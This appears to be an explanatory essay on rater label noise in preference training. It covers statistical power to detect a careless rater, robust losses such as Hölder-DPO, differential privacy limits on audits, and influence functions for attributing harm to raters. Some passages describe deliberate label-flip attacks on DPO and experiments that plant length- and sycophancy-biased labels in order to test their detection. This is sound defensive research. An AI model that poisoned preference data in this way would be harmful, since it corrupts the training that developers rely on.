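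In an experiment closer to the case of a biased rater, Plesner and colleagues replaced the programming tests with a small language model that predicted whether each test would pass. As training went on, this judge gave higher and higher rewards while the programs' true quality peaked early and then declined. Training with a larger judge worked nearly as well as training with the real tests. Each judge was used in only one run, and the judges differed in several ways, so we can't tell from this experiment which kind of error caused the decline.

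Prior knowledge probably matters for preferences as well. A model trained on millions of polite and useful replies has already learned roughly what a helpful answer looks like, so labels that contradict this may have little effect, much as with Qwen in mathematics. Errors should do more harm when the labels teach a company's new rule about when to give legal advice, because the model can learn that rule only from the labels. None of these studies tested this directly.

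Nearly all of the reassuring results are also averages over many prompts, and an average can hide a serious failure on one kind of prompt. Suppose questions about drug doses make up 2% of the test prompts, and bad labels cut the model's win rate on them from 70% to 20%. The overall win rate falls by only 1 point, which is easy to mistake for chance.

Preference training therefore tolerates random errors in up to roughly 30% of labels, when the test is an average score. It fails when the random error rate is close to 50%, and it can fail at a much lower overall rate when the errors are systematic, as when many raters prefer longer answers.

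## Why does tolerance of noise hide the individual rater?

Some arithmetic shows how little one rater's mistakes can change a model that tolerates noise.

### One careless rater among 200

Suppose 200 raters each supply the same number of labels and get 25% of them wrong. Then one rater stops reading the answers and clicks at random, which raises that rater's error rate to 50%. The dataset's noise rate rises by 25 points divided by 200, from 25% to 25.125%.

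A developer who wanted to catch the rater's carelessness through its effect on the model would have to detect a change in the win rate. Gao and colleagues found that, below a noise rate of 30%, each extra point of noise lowered the win rate by less than one point. Even if each point of noise lowered it by a full point, the careless rater would reduce the win rate by only 0.125 points, for example from 50% to 49.875%.

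Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of test prompts that a comparison between two models requires. If each model answers its own separate set of prompts, once each, the formula becomes

$$n=\frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_{\beta})^2\,\big[p_A(1-p_A)+p_B(1-p_B)\big]}{\delta^2},$$

where $n$ is the number of prompts per model, $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the two win rates, and $\delta$ is the difference between them. Take a two-sided test that raises a false alarm 5% of the time and detects a real difference 80% of the time (its power). The two $z$ terms are then 1.96 and 0.84. With win rates near 50% the bracket is about 0.5, and $\delta$ is 0.00125, so the developer needs about 2.5 million prompts for each model. On the steep part of the noise curve, where a point of noise can cost three points of win rate, the figure is about 280,000.

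Because $\delta$ is squared, detecting a rater with one-tenth the share takes a hundred times as many prompts. The table repeats the calculation for some of the datasets described earlier, again for a rater who goes from making 25% errors to clicking at random.

| Rater | Share of labels | Rise in noise rate | Prompts per model, slope 1 | Prompts per model, slope 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of WebGPT's top five | 10% | 2.5 points | 6,300 | 700 |
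| Average of Anthropic's top 20 | 4% | 1 point | 39,000 | 4,400 |
| One of 200 equal raters | 0.5% | 0.125 points | 2.5 million | 280,000 |
| Average in Community Alignment | 0.028% | 0.007 points | 815 million | 91 million |

The same numbers apply to good work. A rater who went from 25% errors to none would lower the noise rate by the same 0.125 points, and a bonus based on the measured improvement would be a bonus for luck. (All of this treats labels as interchangeable, which they aren't if one rater supplied most of the labels on some subject.)

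A recent experiment suggests that even a slope of one may be too steep. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 19,852 comparisons with some of the labels flipped, and measured its win rate against the same model trained on the unflipped labels. With ordinary DPO, the win rate was 45.9% at 10% flips, 41.7% at 20% and 34.5% at 30%. From 20% to 30%, each added point of noise lowered the win rate by about 0.7 points. At that slope, detecting the careless rater would take nearly 5 million prompts.

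The paper's own method, RW-DPO, gives less weight to labels that strongly conflict with the partly trained model's predictions. Its win rates at the same three noise levels were 53.4%, 53.7% and 55.1%. The slope is roughly zero, so testing on more prompts would not reveal a loss of performance. A developer who adopts a more robust method gets a better model but gives up some of whatever chance there was of seeing one rater's effect in it.

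One way that could make the search easier is to give both models the same prompts. Some prompts are hard for both, and comparing the models prompt by prompt removes that shared variation. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work in which this made comparisons several times more powerful. The gain is smaller when chance variation in individual answers is the main problem. In an example of Miller's, a model's chance of success on a prompt is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. For two nearly identical models, sharing prompts then reduces the number of prompts needed from 2.5 million to 1.7 million. Collecting ten answers to each prompt would reduce that number to 170,000, but each model would still have to write 1.7 million answers.

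The second is to use a measurement without that luck, such as which answer in a held-out preference pair the model scores higher. If the two models disagree on only 1% of pairs, testing both on the same set of about 50,000 pairs is enough to detect a difference of 0.125 points. A large developer could easily run a test of that size.

Neither remedy deals with the training seed. Two models trained on identical labels still differ because of random choices such as data order, and testing on more prompts only measures that difference more precisely. Suppose seeds alone give win rates a standard deviation of 1 point, about the spread among Luo and colleagues' repeated DPO runs. The difference between two runs then has a standard deviation of 1.4 points, more than ten times the careless rater's effect. To average out the seed differences, the developer would have to train about 1,000 models with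 the careless labels and 1,000 without them, or about 110 of each at a slope of three.

### How the loss limits a label's pull

Dilution explains most of this, but the training loss also limits the effect of a single label. In DPO, a label's weight is $\sigma(-\hat g)$, where $\hat g$ is the score gap in favor of the rater's choice. This weight never exceeds 1, so a label with a gap of $-30$ has barely more effect than one with a gap of $-3$. Statisticians call this bounded influence. With squared error, a data point's effect grows in proportion to the error, so one extreme value can shift an average by any amount.

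The effect of one flipped label is bounded, but it isn't zero. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) uses simplified models where an answer's score is a weighted sum of fixed features and training adjusts only the weights. In such a model, flipping a pair's label changes that pair's gradient by exactly $\beta v$, whatever the model's current parameters, where $v$ is the difference between the two answers' features. If the model scores the better answer 3 points higher, a correct label pulls toward that answer with a weight of 0.05 and a flipped label pulls away from it with a weight of 0.95, a total difference of 1. If the scores are tied, both weights are 0.5 and the difference is still 1.

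In a dataset of $N$ labels, flipping one label therefore shifts the average gradient by $\beta v/N$. This shift is small because $N$ is large, not because the loss detects that the label is wrong.

Yang, Xu and Lai use this result to defend a model against deliberate sabotage. Their method ranks the pairs by the length of $\beta v$ and discards the ones at the top, where a flipped label would do the most damage, "without attempting to identify the attacked samples". It also discards any honest labels on those pairs. This protects the model by removing the labels through which any rater could have influenced it most, but it doesn't identify the saboteur.

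Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, wanted a loss under which a badly wrong label has no effect at all. To define this they use a version of the influence function. Let $\theta^*(\rho)$ be the parameters after training on data in which a share $\rho$ of the labels has been flipped. The influence of the flips is the rate at which the parameters start to move as $\rho$ rises from zero:

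$$\mathrm{IF}=\left|\frac{\partial\theta^*(\rho)}{\partial\rho}\right|_{\rho=0}.$$

A training objective is redescending if

$$\lim_{\hat r(x,\,y_l)\to\infty}\mathrm{IF}=0,$$

where $y_l$ is the answer that the flipped label wrongly rejects. So the more highly the model rates the rejected answer, the closer the label's influence gets to zero. The term comes from robust statistics, where it describes a pull that first grows with the size of an error and then comes back down.

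DPO fails this test because its weight approaches 1. The noise corrections described earlier fail it as well: cDPO lowers the limit and rDPO raises it, but neither reaches zero. Fujisawa and colleagues' loss, Hölder-DPO, multiplies DPO's weight by an extra factor:

$$w_{\text{DPO}}=\sigma(-\hat g),\qquad w_{\text{Hölder}}=\sigma(\hat g)^{\gamma}\,\sigma(-\hat g).$$

The factor $\sigma(\hat g)$ is the probability that the model gives to the rater's choice. The exponent $\gamma$, which Fujisawa and colleagues normally set to 2, controls how quickly the loss reduces a label's weight as that probability falls.

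| Gap $\hat g$ in favor of the rater's choice | DPO weight | Hölder-DPO weight ($\gamma=2$) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| −1 | 0.73 | 0.05 |
| −3 | 0.95 | 0.002 |
| −6 | 1.00 | 0.000006 |

A label that the model contradicts by 3 points pulls about 445 times less hard than it would in DPO. The loss on one pair is, in practice,

$$\ell_{\text{Hölder}}=-(1+\gamma)\,\sigma(\hat g)^{\gamma}+\gamma\,\sigma(\hat g)^{1+\gamma}.$$

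With $\gamma=2$ it runs from −1, when the model fully accepts the label, to 0, when the model fully rejects it. The DPO loss on a rejected label keeps growing as the model moves away from it, so the model always gains something by giving ground. In Hölder-DPO the loss flattens out, and writing off a hopeless label costs at most 1. (This practical version replaces an integral with an average over the training pairs. Apart from a constant, that multiplies the weight in the table by another $\sigma(-\hat g)$, which is close to 1 for extreme flips.)

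The proof assumes that fewer than half of the labels are wrong, that the gradients of the model's log-probabilities are bounded and change smoothly, and that some setting of the parameters reproduces the clean preferences exactly. Its most demanding assumption is that a model near that setting would give flipped labels almost no probability, or more exactly that the average of $\sigma(\hat g)^\gamma$ over the flipped labels is close to zero. This is reasonable for errors such as preferring gibberish to a good answer, but much less so for mistakes on close pairs, which the Bradley-Terry model predicts will be the most common kind. With a true gap of 1, a flipped label has a probability of 27%, and the table shows that it still has some influence on training.

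### Finding a bad label that had no effect

Hölder-DPO makes bad labels easier to find by preventing them from influencing the model. Because the model hasn't learned to fit these labels, it still gives them a low probability, and Fujisawa and colleagues use that probability to identify them.

After training, they compute $\sigma(\hat g_i)$ for every label $i$ in the dataset and estimate the noise rate as

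$$\hat\rho=1-\frac{\frac1N\sum_i s_i^{\gamma}}{\sum_i s_i^{1+\gamma}},\qquad s_i=\frac{\sigma(\hat g_i)}{\sum_j\sigma(\hat g_j)}.$$

They then sort the labels by probability and flag the lowest $N\hat\rho$. This requires no labels known to be correct. In the ideal case, where the model gives every correct label a probability of 1 and every wrong label a probability of 0, the fraction in the formula equals the share of correct labels and the estimate is exact.

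On film reviews with 40% of the labels flipped, 93% of the labels the method flagged had been flipped. But it estimated the noise rate at only 24%, so it flagged too few labels and caught about 55% of the flips. Raising $\gamma$ to 6 brought the estimate to 41% and caught about 86% of the flips, but 17% of the flagged labels had not been flipped. Detection was nearly perfect on HH_Golden, which has wide gaps in quality.

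The careless rater's worst labels hardly change a model trained with Hölder-DPO, though they would have influenced one trained with ordinary DPO. Yet a developer using Hölder-DPO can often tell that these labels are wrong. When Fujisawa and colleagues deleted the labels their method had flagged in Anthropic's original data, every method they tried produced a better model. Ordinary DPO on the cleaned data even beat Hölder-DPO on the uncleaned data.

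Fujisawa and colleagues estimated that about 25% of the labels in Anthropic's dataset were wrong, but their formula counts real uncertainty as error. Suppose that no label is wrong, but half of the pairs are clear (probability 1) and half are toss-ups (probability 0.5 for either answer). With $\gamma=2$, the formula gives a noise rate of 17%. Something like this may have happened with Anthropic's data. When the researchers read the flagged examples, they often found prompts that a model ought to refuse, paired with two answers that both supplied the information. A rater who has to choose between those has no right answer to give. The researchers also acknowledge that their method treats the majority's opinion as the truth and minority opinions as noise to filter out.

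Luo and colleagues prove that no method can do very well with only one label per pair. Imagine a detector that knows the true gap $d$ between two answers and only has to decide whether a label is reliable or reversed, when both are equally likely beforehand. It still errs with a probability of at least

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{|d|}},$$

which is 27% for a gap of 1 and 5% for a gap of 3. The reason is that honest raters sometimes choose the worse answer, so a surprising label may be an honest one. To find every reversed label in a dataset of $n$ pairs, a detector needs gaps of about $\log n$, or 12 for the 162,000 comparisons in Anthropic's collection. Bradley-Terry gives an honest rater about a 1 in 160,000 chance of choosing the worse answer across such a gap.

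In practice the flags are rough. In Luo and colleagues' simulations, where flips occurred only on clear-cut pairs, their method caught 95% of the flips and wrongly flagged under 1% of the clean labels. With a real language model and random flips, it caught 30 to 31% of the flips and wrongly flagged 11 to 13% of the clean labels, and at best half of the labels it flagged were flips.

Rough flags can be enough to judge a rater, because mistakes in flagging individual labels average out over many labels. Suppose the flags catch 30% of wrong labels but also flag 12% of correct ones. A normal rater with 25% errors would have 16.5% of their labels flagged, and the careless rater would have 21%. If the developer knows the normal rate from everyone else's labels, about 570 labels from one rater are enough to tell the two apart with the same false-alarm rate and power as before. Testing all 200 raters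 at once requires a stricter threshold and about 1,400 labels from each. A few weeks of work could therefore be enough to identify the careless rater, whose effect on the win rate took 2.5 million prompts to detect.

A rater who received harder pairs than the others, or who held an unpopular view of what "helpful" means, would collect extra flags just as a careless rater would.

### A limit on every possible test

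A careless rater is hard to detect with the tests discussed so far. Differential privacy mathematically guarantees a limit on what any test of the finished model, including one nobody has thought of, can reveal about a single rater. It is meant to protect the people behind the data, but it also limits what an auditor can learn about them. *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of investment advisers whose labels on financial advice could reveal their own strategies.

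Let $M$ be a training procedure with some randomness in it, and let $D$ and $D'$ be two datasets that differ only in one rater's labels. The procedure satisfies rater-level differential privacy with parameter $\varepsilon$ if, for every set $O$ of possible trained models,

$$\Pr[M(D)\in O]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in O].$$

A small $\varepsilon$ means that the rater's labels barely change the probability of getting any particular model. (This $\varepsilon$ is unrelated to the small change in weight in the influence function. Many versions also allow a small extra probability $\delta$, omitted here.)

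*The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (2013) proves that this condition is equivalent to a limit on false alarms and missed detections, an interpretation that *Hypothesis Testing Interpretations and Renyi Differential Privacy* (2019) credits to Wasserman and Zhou. Suppose that an auditor looks at the finished model and has to decide whether a particular rater clicked at random. Whatever rule the auditor uses, there is some set of models that leads to an accusation. Take that as $O$. The probability of accusing a careless rater is then at most $e^\varepsilon$ times the probability of accusing a careful one. As *Empirical Auditing of Edge-Private Graph Generators* (2026) sets out, a matching limit applies to the chance of clearing a rater, so a test with a false-positive rate of $\alpha$ has a power of at most

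$$\min\big\{e^{\varepsilon}\alpha,\;1-e^{-\varepsilon}(1-\alpha)\big\}.$$

With $\varepsilon=0.1$, an auditor who accuses $\alpha=5\%$ of careful raters will catch at most 5.5% of careless ones, which is barely better than accusing raters at random. The limit rises to 13.6% with $\varepsilon=1$ and to 95% with $\varepsilon=3$, where the guarantee hardly restricts this auditor. *Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees via Operationally Equivalent ε* (2026) expresses privacy guarantees as such limits on power, which are easier to interpret than $\varepsilon$.

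The auditor in the dilution example wanted 80% power with 5% false alarms. That is possible only if $e^\varepsilon$ is at least 16, or $\varepsilon$ at least 2.8. Below that, no number of test prompts is enough. The auditor can learn more about the trained model by using more prompts, but even perfect knowledge of it doesn't help if training could have produced much the same model either way.

The guarantee covers what people can learn from the trained model. A developer that keeps the raw labels can still check them directly and dismiss a rater who fails the check, even if the model was trained with $\varepsilon=0.1$.

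A stronger arrangement hides the labels from the developer too. In a method called randomized response, software flips each label at random before the developer receives it. *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* (2025) gives the flip probability as

$$\frac{1}{e^{\varepsilon}+1},$$

which is 27% for $\varepsilon=1$. If the original labels were perfect, 27% noise would be within the range that training tolerates well. So tolerance of noise is what makes this kind of privacy affordable. Real labels already contain mistakes, though. If 25% of them are wrong to begin with, the extra flips raise the noise rate to 38%, close to the steep part of the curve.

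This guarantee covers one label, and it weakens as a rater's labels add up. Suppose the developer mixes in pairs with known answers and sees only the randomized labels. A normal rater with a 25% error rate will appear to get 38% of these pairs wrong, and a careless one 50%. About 140 such pairs are enough to tell the two apart with 80% power, even though each label has $\varepsilon=1$. For all 140 labels together, the guarantee is only $\varepsilon=140$, which is too weak to protect the rater.

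Zhang and colleagues analyze how to protect the rater instead of the label. If a rater supplies $m$ labels and the total guarantee is $\varepsilon$, each label gets only $\varepsilon/m$. For 100 labels and $\varepsilon=1$, the software has to flip 49.75% of them. The wrong labels then cancel all but 0.5% of the signal, and by the $1/(1-2\rho)^2$ rule from the theory of rDPO, training needs 40,000 times as many labels to compensate. In their analysis, the reward model's error grows with $\sqrt m$ when the number of raters is fixed, so collecting more labels from each rater makes the model worse.

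Their alternative keeps the labels unchanged. It averages the gradients from each rater's labels, discards raters whose averages are far from the rest, and adds noise to the combined result. The theoretical error now shrinks as raters contribute more labels. But the developer has to hold the unaltered labels, so the guarantee again applies only to the trained model.

### Does robust training make raters untraceable?

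A noise-tolerant model doesn't automatically hide its raters, even though robustness and privacy both require that a few people's data shouldn't change the result much. In *Private Robust Estimation by Stabilizing Convex Relaxations*, Kothari, Manurangsi and Velingker (2021) point out two differences between them. Privacy has to hold for every possible dataset, while claims of robustness make sense only under assumptions about where the clean data came from. Privacy also has to cover ordinary data points, not just outliers.

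The median shows both gaps. It is the standard example of a robust statistic because replacing a few values with extreme ones hardly moves it when most of the data lie close together. But if 101 people vote and the result is 51 to 50, the median is the majority's choice, and one ordinary voter in the majority can reverse it by switching. Anyone who knows the other 100 votes can work out that person's vote from the result.

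Preference training can have the same problem. If raters split almost evenly on how a model should handle some kind of question, a single rater may determine the model's behavior there without changing the average win rate. Hölder-DPO doesn't prevent this because, as the table of weights shows, it gives the most weight to labels on close pairs. It suppresses labels to which the model assigns very low probability, so if anything, it hides a careless rater's worst mistakes more than it hides a careful rater's useful work on hard pairs.

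A rater's labels can also leave traces that an average score misses, and the obvious place to look for them is in the pairs that rater labeled. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, trained 25 reward models on different subsets of the same data, with each rater's labels in 20 of the 25 subsets. They did this for two datasets, one drawn from Community Alignment. For the great majority of pairs, models trained on the rater's labels were more likely to predict the rater's preferred answer than models trained without them. The effect was strongest where the rater had expressed a strong preference.

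The experiment doesn't isolate any one rater's effect, because each model's training left out about a fifth of the raters at once, and having five held-out models per pair makes the estimate noisy. But it does show that training has local effects. Other work also suggests this. *Command A* (2025), a technical report from the AI company Cohere, describes reward models that memorized so much that their performance collapsed when they were trained on the same data a second time. *Exposing Privacy Gaps* (2024) studies attacks that try to determine whether a given preference pair was in a model's training data. It argues that DPO overfits preference data more than PPO, the reinforcement-learning algorithm that developers often use with a reward model. This would make DPO-trained models easier to attack.

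Theorists have found connections between privacy and robustness, but these have limits. A private method is somewhat robust because if changing one person's data barely affects the result, changing a few people's data can't affect it much either. *From Robustness to Privacy and Back* (2023) puts the share of corrupted data that such a method can withstand at about $1/(n\varepsilon)$ for $n$ people. With 200 raters and $\varepsilon=0.1$, that is 5%, or ten raters. The paper also shows that, for problems with few unknowns, the best possible private method has essentially the same error as the best method robust to that much corruption.

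Making a robust method private takes an extra step. *Robustness Implies Privacy in Statistical Estimation* (Hopkins, Kamath and colleagues, 2024) gives a general recipe, which draws the answer at random and makes an answer less likely the more data points someone would have to change before the robust method returned it. This randomness provides the privacy, and ordinary DPO has nothing like it. Training seeds are random too, but nobody has calibrated their effect to cover every possible change in a rater's labels. Hopkins and colleagues prove that their recipe works for problems such as estimating an average in many dimensions, and describe the wider relationship between robustness and privacy as "more subtle". *Computation-Utility-Privacy Tradeoffs in Bayesian Estimation* (2026) uses conversions in both directions between the two, again for statistical estimation. None of these theorems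 covers language model training.

Natural mistakes don't provide privacy either. A dataset in which 27% of the labels are wrong has as much noise as one that went through randomized response with $\varepsilon=1$, but it lacks the privacy guarantee. Randomized response flips every label with the same known probability, regardless of the pair or rater. People make more mistakes on some pairs than on others, and a distinctive pattern of mistakes may make a rater easier to recognize.

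Privacy for raters can conflict with robustness, because adding it can make a model more sensitive to someone who tampers with the stored labels. *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (Zhou, Wu and Orabona, 2025) compares two cases. In the first, an adversary corrupts some labels before software randomizes all of them. In the second, the adversary corrupts labels after the randomization. Learning is harder in the second case. A likely reason is that the learner has to scale up the weakened signal to undo the randomization. At $\varepsilon=1$, this multiplies each label's contribution by about 2.2, including those of labels the adversary changed after the randomization.

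Failing to find one rater's effect is weak evidence that the rater is hidden. *Observational Auditing of Label Privacy* (2025) notes that a proof of differential privacy sets an upper bound on leakage, while a successful audit sets a lower bound. When an audit fails, the auditor may only have measured the wrong thing. A developer could compare win rates on a million prompts, find nothing, and still detect the careless rater's clicks in the scores the model gives to that rater's own pairs.

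## How do influence functions estimate one rater's effect?

An influence function estimates a rater's effect from one trained model, so the developer doesn't have to detect a tiny difference between two models. It can estimate an effect of a thousandth of a percentage point as easily as one of ten points. Checking such a small estimate is harder, because the obvious check is to train again without the rater, and the developer would then have to detect that tiny difference.

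### Adding up a rater's labels

Summing the estimated effects of a rater's labels assumes that deleting one label has the same effect whether or not the rater's other labels are still in the data. This is nearly true for a rater who supplied a small part of the evidence on every subject, but it can be badly wrong for a rater who supplied much of the evidence on some subject.

In the earlier toy model, the average of 100 numbers, suppose that one rater supplied 20 of them, each 10 above the average. The formula predicts that deleting one of these lowers the average by 0.1, so deleting all 20 should lower it by 2. The actual decrease is 2.5, because each deletion leaves the remaining high numbers further above the average and makes each of them a larger share of what is left.

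Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, worked out the size of this error for linear regression. If a dataset contains $c$ identical copies of an example, removing all of them has

$$\frac{c(1-h)}{1-ch}$$

times the effect of removing one. Here $h$ is the example's leverage, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how far the example controls the model's prediction for it. The influence function also slightly underestimates the effect of removing a single copy. Altogether, the summed estimate equals the true effect multiplied by $1-ch$. In the toy model, each number has a leverage of 1/100, so the sum is 80% of the true effect.

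For a rater with 0.5% of the labels, spread evenly over all subjects, the error is negligible. But a label has more leverage when fewer other labels cover the same subject. Suppose only 50 labels in the dataset affect how the model answers questions about drug interactions, each with a leverage of 1/50, and one rater supplied 40 of them. Then $ch$ is 0.8, and the rater's true effect on those answers is five times the sum. The formula is therefore least accurate for a rater who supplied most of the labels on a narrow subject, which is also where one rater is most likely to change the model's answers.

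The sum can also be too large, which Hu and colleagues call cancellation. Removing one example may move the fitted line closer to a second example, or past it, so removing the second as well does little or partly reverses the change. Removing both can then have a smaller effect than removing just one, even if each has a large effect alone.

A different error arises when the quantity being measured is a loss. Suppose the developer judges the toy model by half the squared difference between its average and a trusted value, and the two match. The loss is then at its minimum, where its slope is zero, so each label and the rater as a whole have an influence of exactly zero. Yet deleting the rater's 20 numbers moves the average by 2.5 and raises the loss from 0 to about 3.1.

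Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, add a term to correct for this:

$$\Delta_r\approx\frac1n\sum_{i\in r}\nabla_\theta f^{\top}u_i+\frac{1}{2n^2}\sum_{i\in r}\sum_{j\in r}u_i^{\top}H_f\,u_j,\qquad u_i=H^{-1}\nabla_\theta\ell_i.$$

The first part is the usual sum. The second part sums over every pairing of the rater's labels, using $H_f$, the matrix of second derivatives of the measurement $f$. This second part is large when the labels push the model in similar directions. In the toy model, 400 pairings each contribute $0.1\times0.1$, and half of the total is 2, which is still below 3.1 but much better than zero.

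To test the correction, Heo and colleagues trained small models on six tasks and retrained them without groups of examples chosen to be similar. On the harder tasks, the usual sum ranked the groups almost at random. The correction improved the rank correlation with the true effects by up to 0.67, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. A rater with a consistent habit may well produce a group of similar labels like these.

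The same problem appeared in a larger model. Heo and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to follow instructions, using influence scores to select 5% of about 270,000 examples. Selecting the examples with the highest individual scores produced an average of 57.3 on seven tasks, worse than the 63.0 from random selection. Adding the interaction term, which limits redundancy among the selected examples, raised the average to 66.9.

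The underestimate tends to grow when a model has at least as many adjustable parameters as training examples. In *Rescaled Influence Functions*, Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025) divide each example's influence by $1-h$ to correct for its leverage, $h$. In their tests on logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of features into a probability, the sums of corrected influences closely matched the results of retraining with up to 5% of the data removed.

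Their correction, dividing by $1-1/50$, would raise the drug-interaction estimate by only 2%, when it should be five times as large. The proof behind the method assumes that different examples pull the model in nearly unrelated directions, and a rater who repeats one strong preference breaks that assumption.

### An early test on crowdworkers

*On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (Koh, Ang and colleagues, 2019) compared summed influences with the results of actual retraining for real crowdworkers. The data came from MultiNLI, which contains 392,702 language examples by 380 people. Each worker read a sentence and wrote a second one that agreed with it, contradicted it or was neutral. For example, given "Met my first girlfriend that way", one worker wrote the contradiction "I didn't meet my first girlfriend until later."

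The model was a logistic regression that represented each sentence by the average of its word vectors, which are lists of numbers that encode the meanings of words. It chose the correct relation 50.4% of the time, when guessing would get a third right. It was simple enough for the researchers to retrain it repeatedly, leaving out one worker's data each time. The rank correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.77 to 0.86, depending on the genre of the test sentences, so for this model, summed influences put the workers in roughly the right order.

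In separate 2019 tests on five datasets, Koh and colleagues built groups of up to a quarter of the data and found correlations of 0.89 to 0.99 between predicted and actual effects. The predicted sizes were often far off, and usually too small. The correlations were still much better than the near-random rankings in the 2026 experiments, but the 2019 models were all binary or multiclass logistic regressions, whose loss has a single minimum, while the 2026 tests included neural networks.

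Workers who wrote more examples didn't reliably have more influence. A worker's effect also depended on genre. A worker who improved the model on fiction, face-to-face conversation and a report on the September 11 attacks tended to make it worse on travel guides, government documents and letters, or the other way round. The number of examples the worker had written in each genre didn't explain the pattern. A single score for such a worker would combine gains in some genres with losses in others, so it would depend on how many test sentences came from each genre.

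The paper contradicts itself about whether the most prolific worker's 35,000 examples, 9% of the dataset, helped the model. It defines a worker's influence as the predicted change in test loss when that worker's examples are removed. This worker's influence was negative, so removing the examples should have lowered the loss and improved the model. According to the appendix, the worker did lower performance on many genres. But the main text reports that retraining without the worker made overall performance worse, which would mean that the examples were useful. If pay depended on the estimate, a mix-up like this would penalize a worker who should have received a bonus.

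These workers also wrote half of each example, so their influence includes the effect of their vocabulary and choice of subject. In most preference data, by contrast, a model writes both answers and the rater only chooses between them. Deleting the rater's labeled pairs removes the answers too, so the estimated effect combines the value of those answers as data with the value of the rater's judgement.

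Another experiment by Koh and colleagues is closer to pure labeling, though the labelers were automatic rules. Each rule looked for certain wording and marked whether a sentence stated that a chemical causes a disease. Rules that labeled more sentences had more influence, but more accurate rules did not. The researchers suspect this was partly because each rule could give only "yes" labels or only "no" labels, so removing a rule that labeled many sentences shifted the model toward the opposite answer.

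### Running the calculation on a large reward model

A reward model for language is far bigger. Min and colleagues kept the original parameters of Llama-3-8B fixed and trained 42 million additional ones. The Hessian for just those 42 million has about $1.8\times10^{15}$ entries and would fill 7 petabytes, so it is impractical to store, let alone invert.

The calculation starts with a gradient for each label. For the reward-model loss,

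$$\nabla_\phi\ell_i=-\sigma(-g_i)\,\big[\nabla_\phi r_\phi(x,y_w)-\nabla_\phi r_\phi(x,y_l)\big].$$

The term in brackets gives the direction that most quickly widens the score gap between the two answers. The weight in front of it works as it does in DPO, so labels that contradict the model have the largest gradients. One gradient takes 160 megabytes, so a dataset of 100,000 pairs needs 15.6 terabytes.

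To avoid inverting the Hessian, Min and colleagues used an existing approximation called DataInf. Writing $v_j$ for the gradient of label $j$, it replaces the inverse with

$$H^{-1}\approx\frac{1}{n\lambda}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(I-\frac{v_jv_j^{\top}}{\lambda+v_j^{\top}v_j}\right),$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\lambda$ is a small positive constant. Each term in the sum, divided by $\lambda$, is the exact inverse of a simple matrix built from one label's gradient. DataInf averages these inverses, whereas the true calculation would average the matrices first and then invert the result. The two aren't the same. For the numbers 1 and 3, the inverse of the average is 0.5, but the average of the inverses is 0.67. In the worst case, the error grows with the square of the number of parameters in a layer. Min and colleagues couldn't measure the actual error, because the exact calculation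 is infeasible for a model of this size.

With this substitution, each influence requires only dot products between gradients:

$$\mathcal I_f(i)\approx-\frac{1}{n\lambda}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(a^{\top}v_i-\frac{(a^{\top}v_j)(v_j^{\top}v_i)}{\lambda+v_j^{\top}v_j}\right),\qquad a=\nabla_\phi f.$$

The gradients can therefore be compressed, as long as their dot products stay about the same. The researchers shuffled the 42 million entries of each gradient, flipped the signs of about half of them at random, and summed the entries in 65,536 bins. They used the same shuffle and sign flips for every gradient. In the dot product of two compressed gradients, the unwanted products between different entries have random signs and mostly cancel. Each gradient shrinks to 256 kilobytes, so 100,000 of them fit in 24.4 gigabytes.

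Compressing the gradients for 100,000 pairs took 11.1 hours, and calculating all the influences took another 92 seconds. DataInf without compression took 28.8 hours and detected biased labels about equally well. Once a developer has the influence of each label, adding them up by rater takes almost no extra computation, whether there are 20 raters or 3,603.

The remaining quantity, the vector $a$, depends on the validation set, the trusted preference pairs on which the developer measures the loss. The choice of validation set, like any choice of $f$, determines what counts as harm.

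### Finding labels that share a bias

To test whether influence functions could find biased labels, Min and colleagues planted some in two sets of 15,000 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data. In the first set, they marked the longer answer as the winner in a fifth of the pairs, which flipped 6.56% of all the labels. In the second, they flipped 4.17% of the labels to favor the more sycophantic answer, the one that two language models had scored as flattering or agreeing with the user more.

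The detection score in the table is the probability that a randomly chosen flipped label looks more harmful than a randomly chosen unflipped one, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Planted bias | Influence function | Best of four simpler scores | Unflipped labels flagged when catching 80% of flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.800 | 0.616 | 34% |
| Sycophancy | 0.711 | 0.585 | 51% |

The best of the simpler scores flags labels to which the reward model gives a low probability. Hölder-DPO also finds errors this way, but its loss is designed to stop the model from learning them. Here the researchers trained with the ordinary loss for four passes through the data, so the model may have learned many of the flipped labels. Influence also did better than asking GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5 Pro to judge the pairs.

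The scores are good for ranking suspects but not for convicting them. Because flips were rare, a threshold low enough to catch 80% of them flagged mostly other labels. Only about one flagged label in seven was a planted flip in the length experiment, and one in 16 in the sycophancy experiment. (Some of the others were probably real mistakes by the original raters.)

The choice of validation set could reverse the result. The score of 0.800 came from validation pairs in which the better answer was the shorter one. When the researchers used pairs in which the better answer was longer, the score fell to 0.202, far below chance, because the method now rated the same flipped labels as unusually helpful. With short-answer pairs from HelpSteer2, whose prompts and answers are quite different from Anthropic's, the score was 0.620. The size of the set mattered less, since 50 well-chosen pairs worked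 nearly as well as the full set. A developer who wanted to score raters for brevity would therefore need few trusted labels, but a rater who prefers detailed answers could fairly object to the choice of labels.

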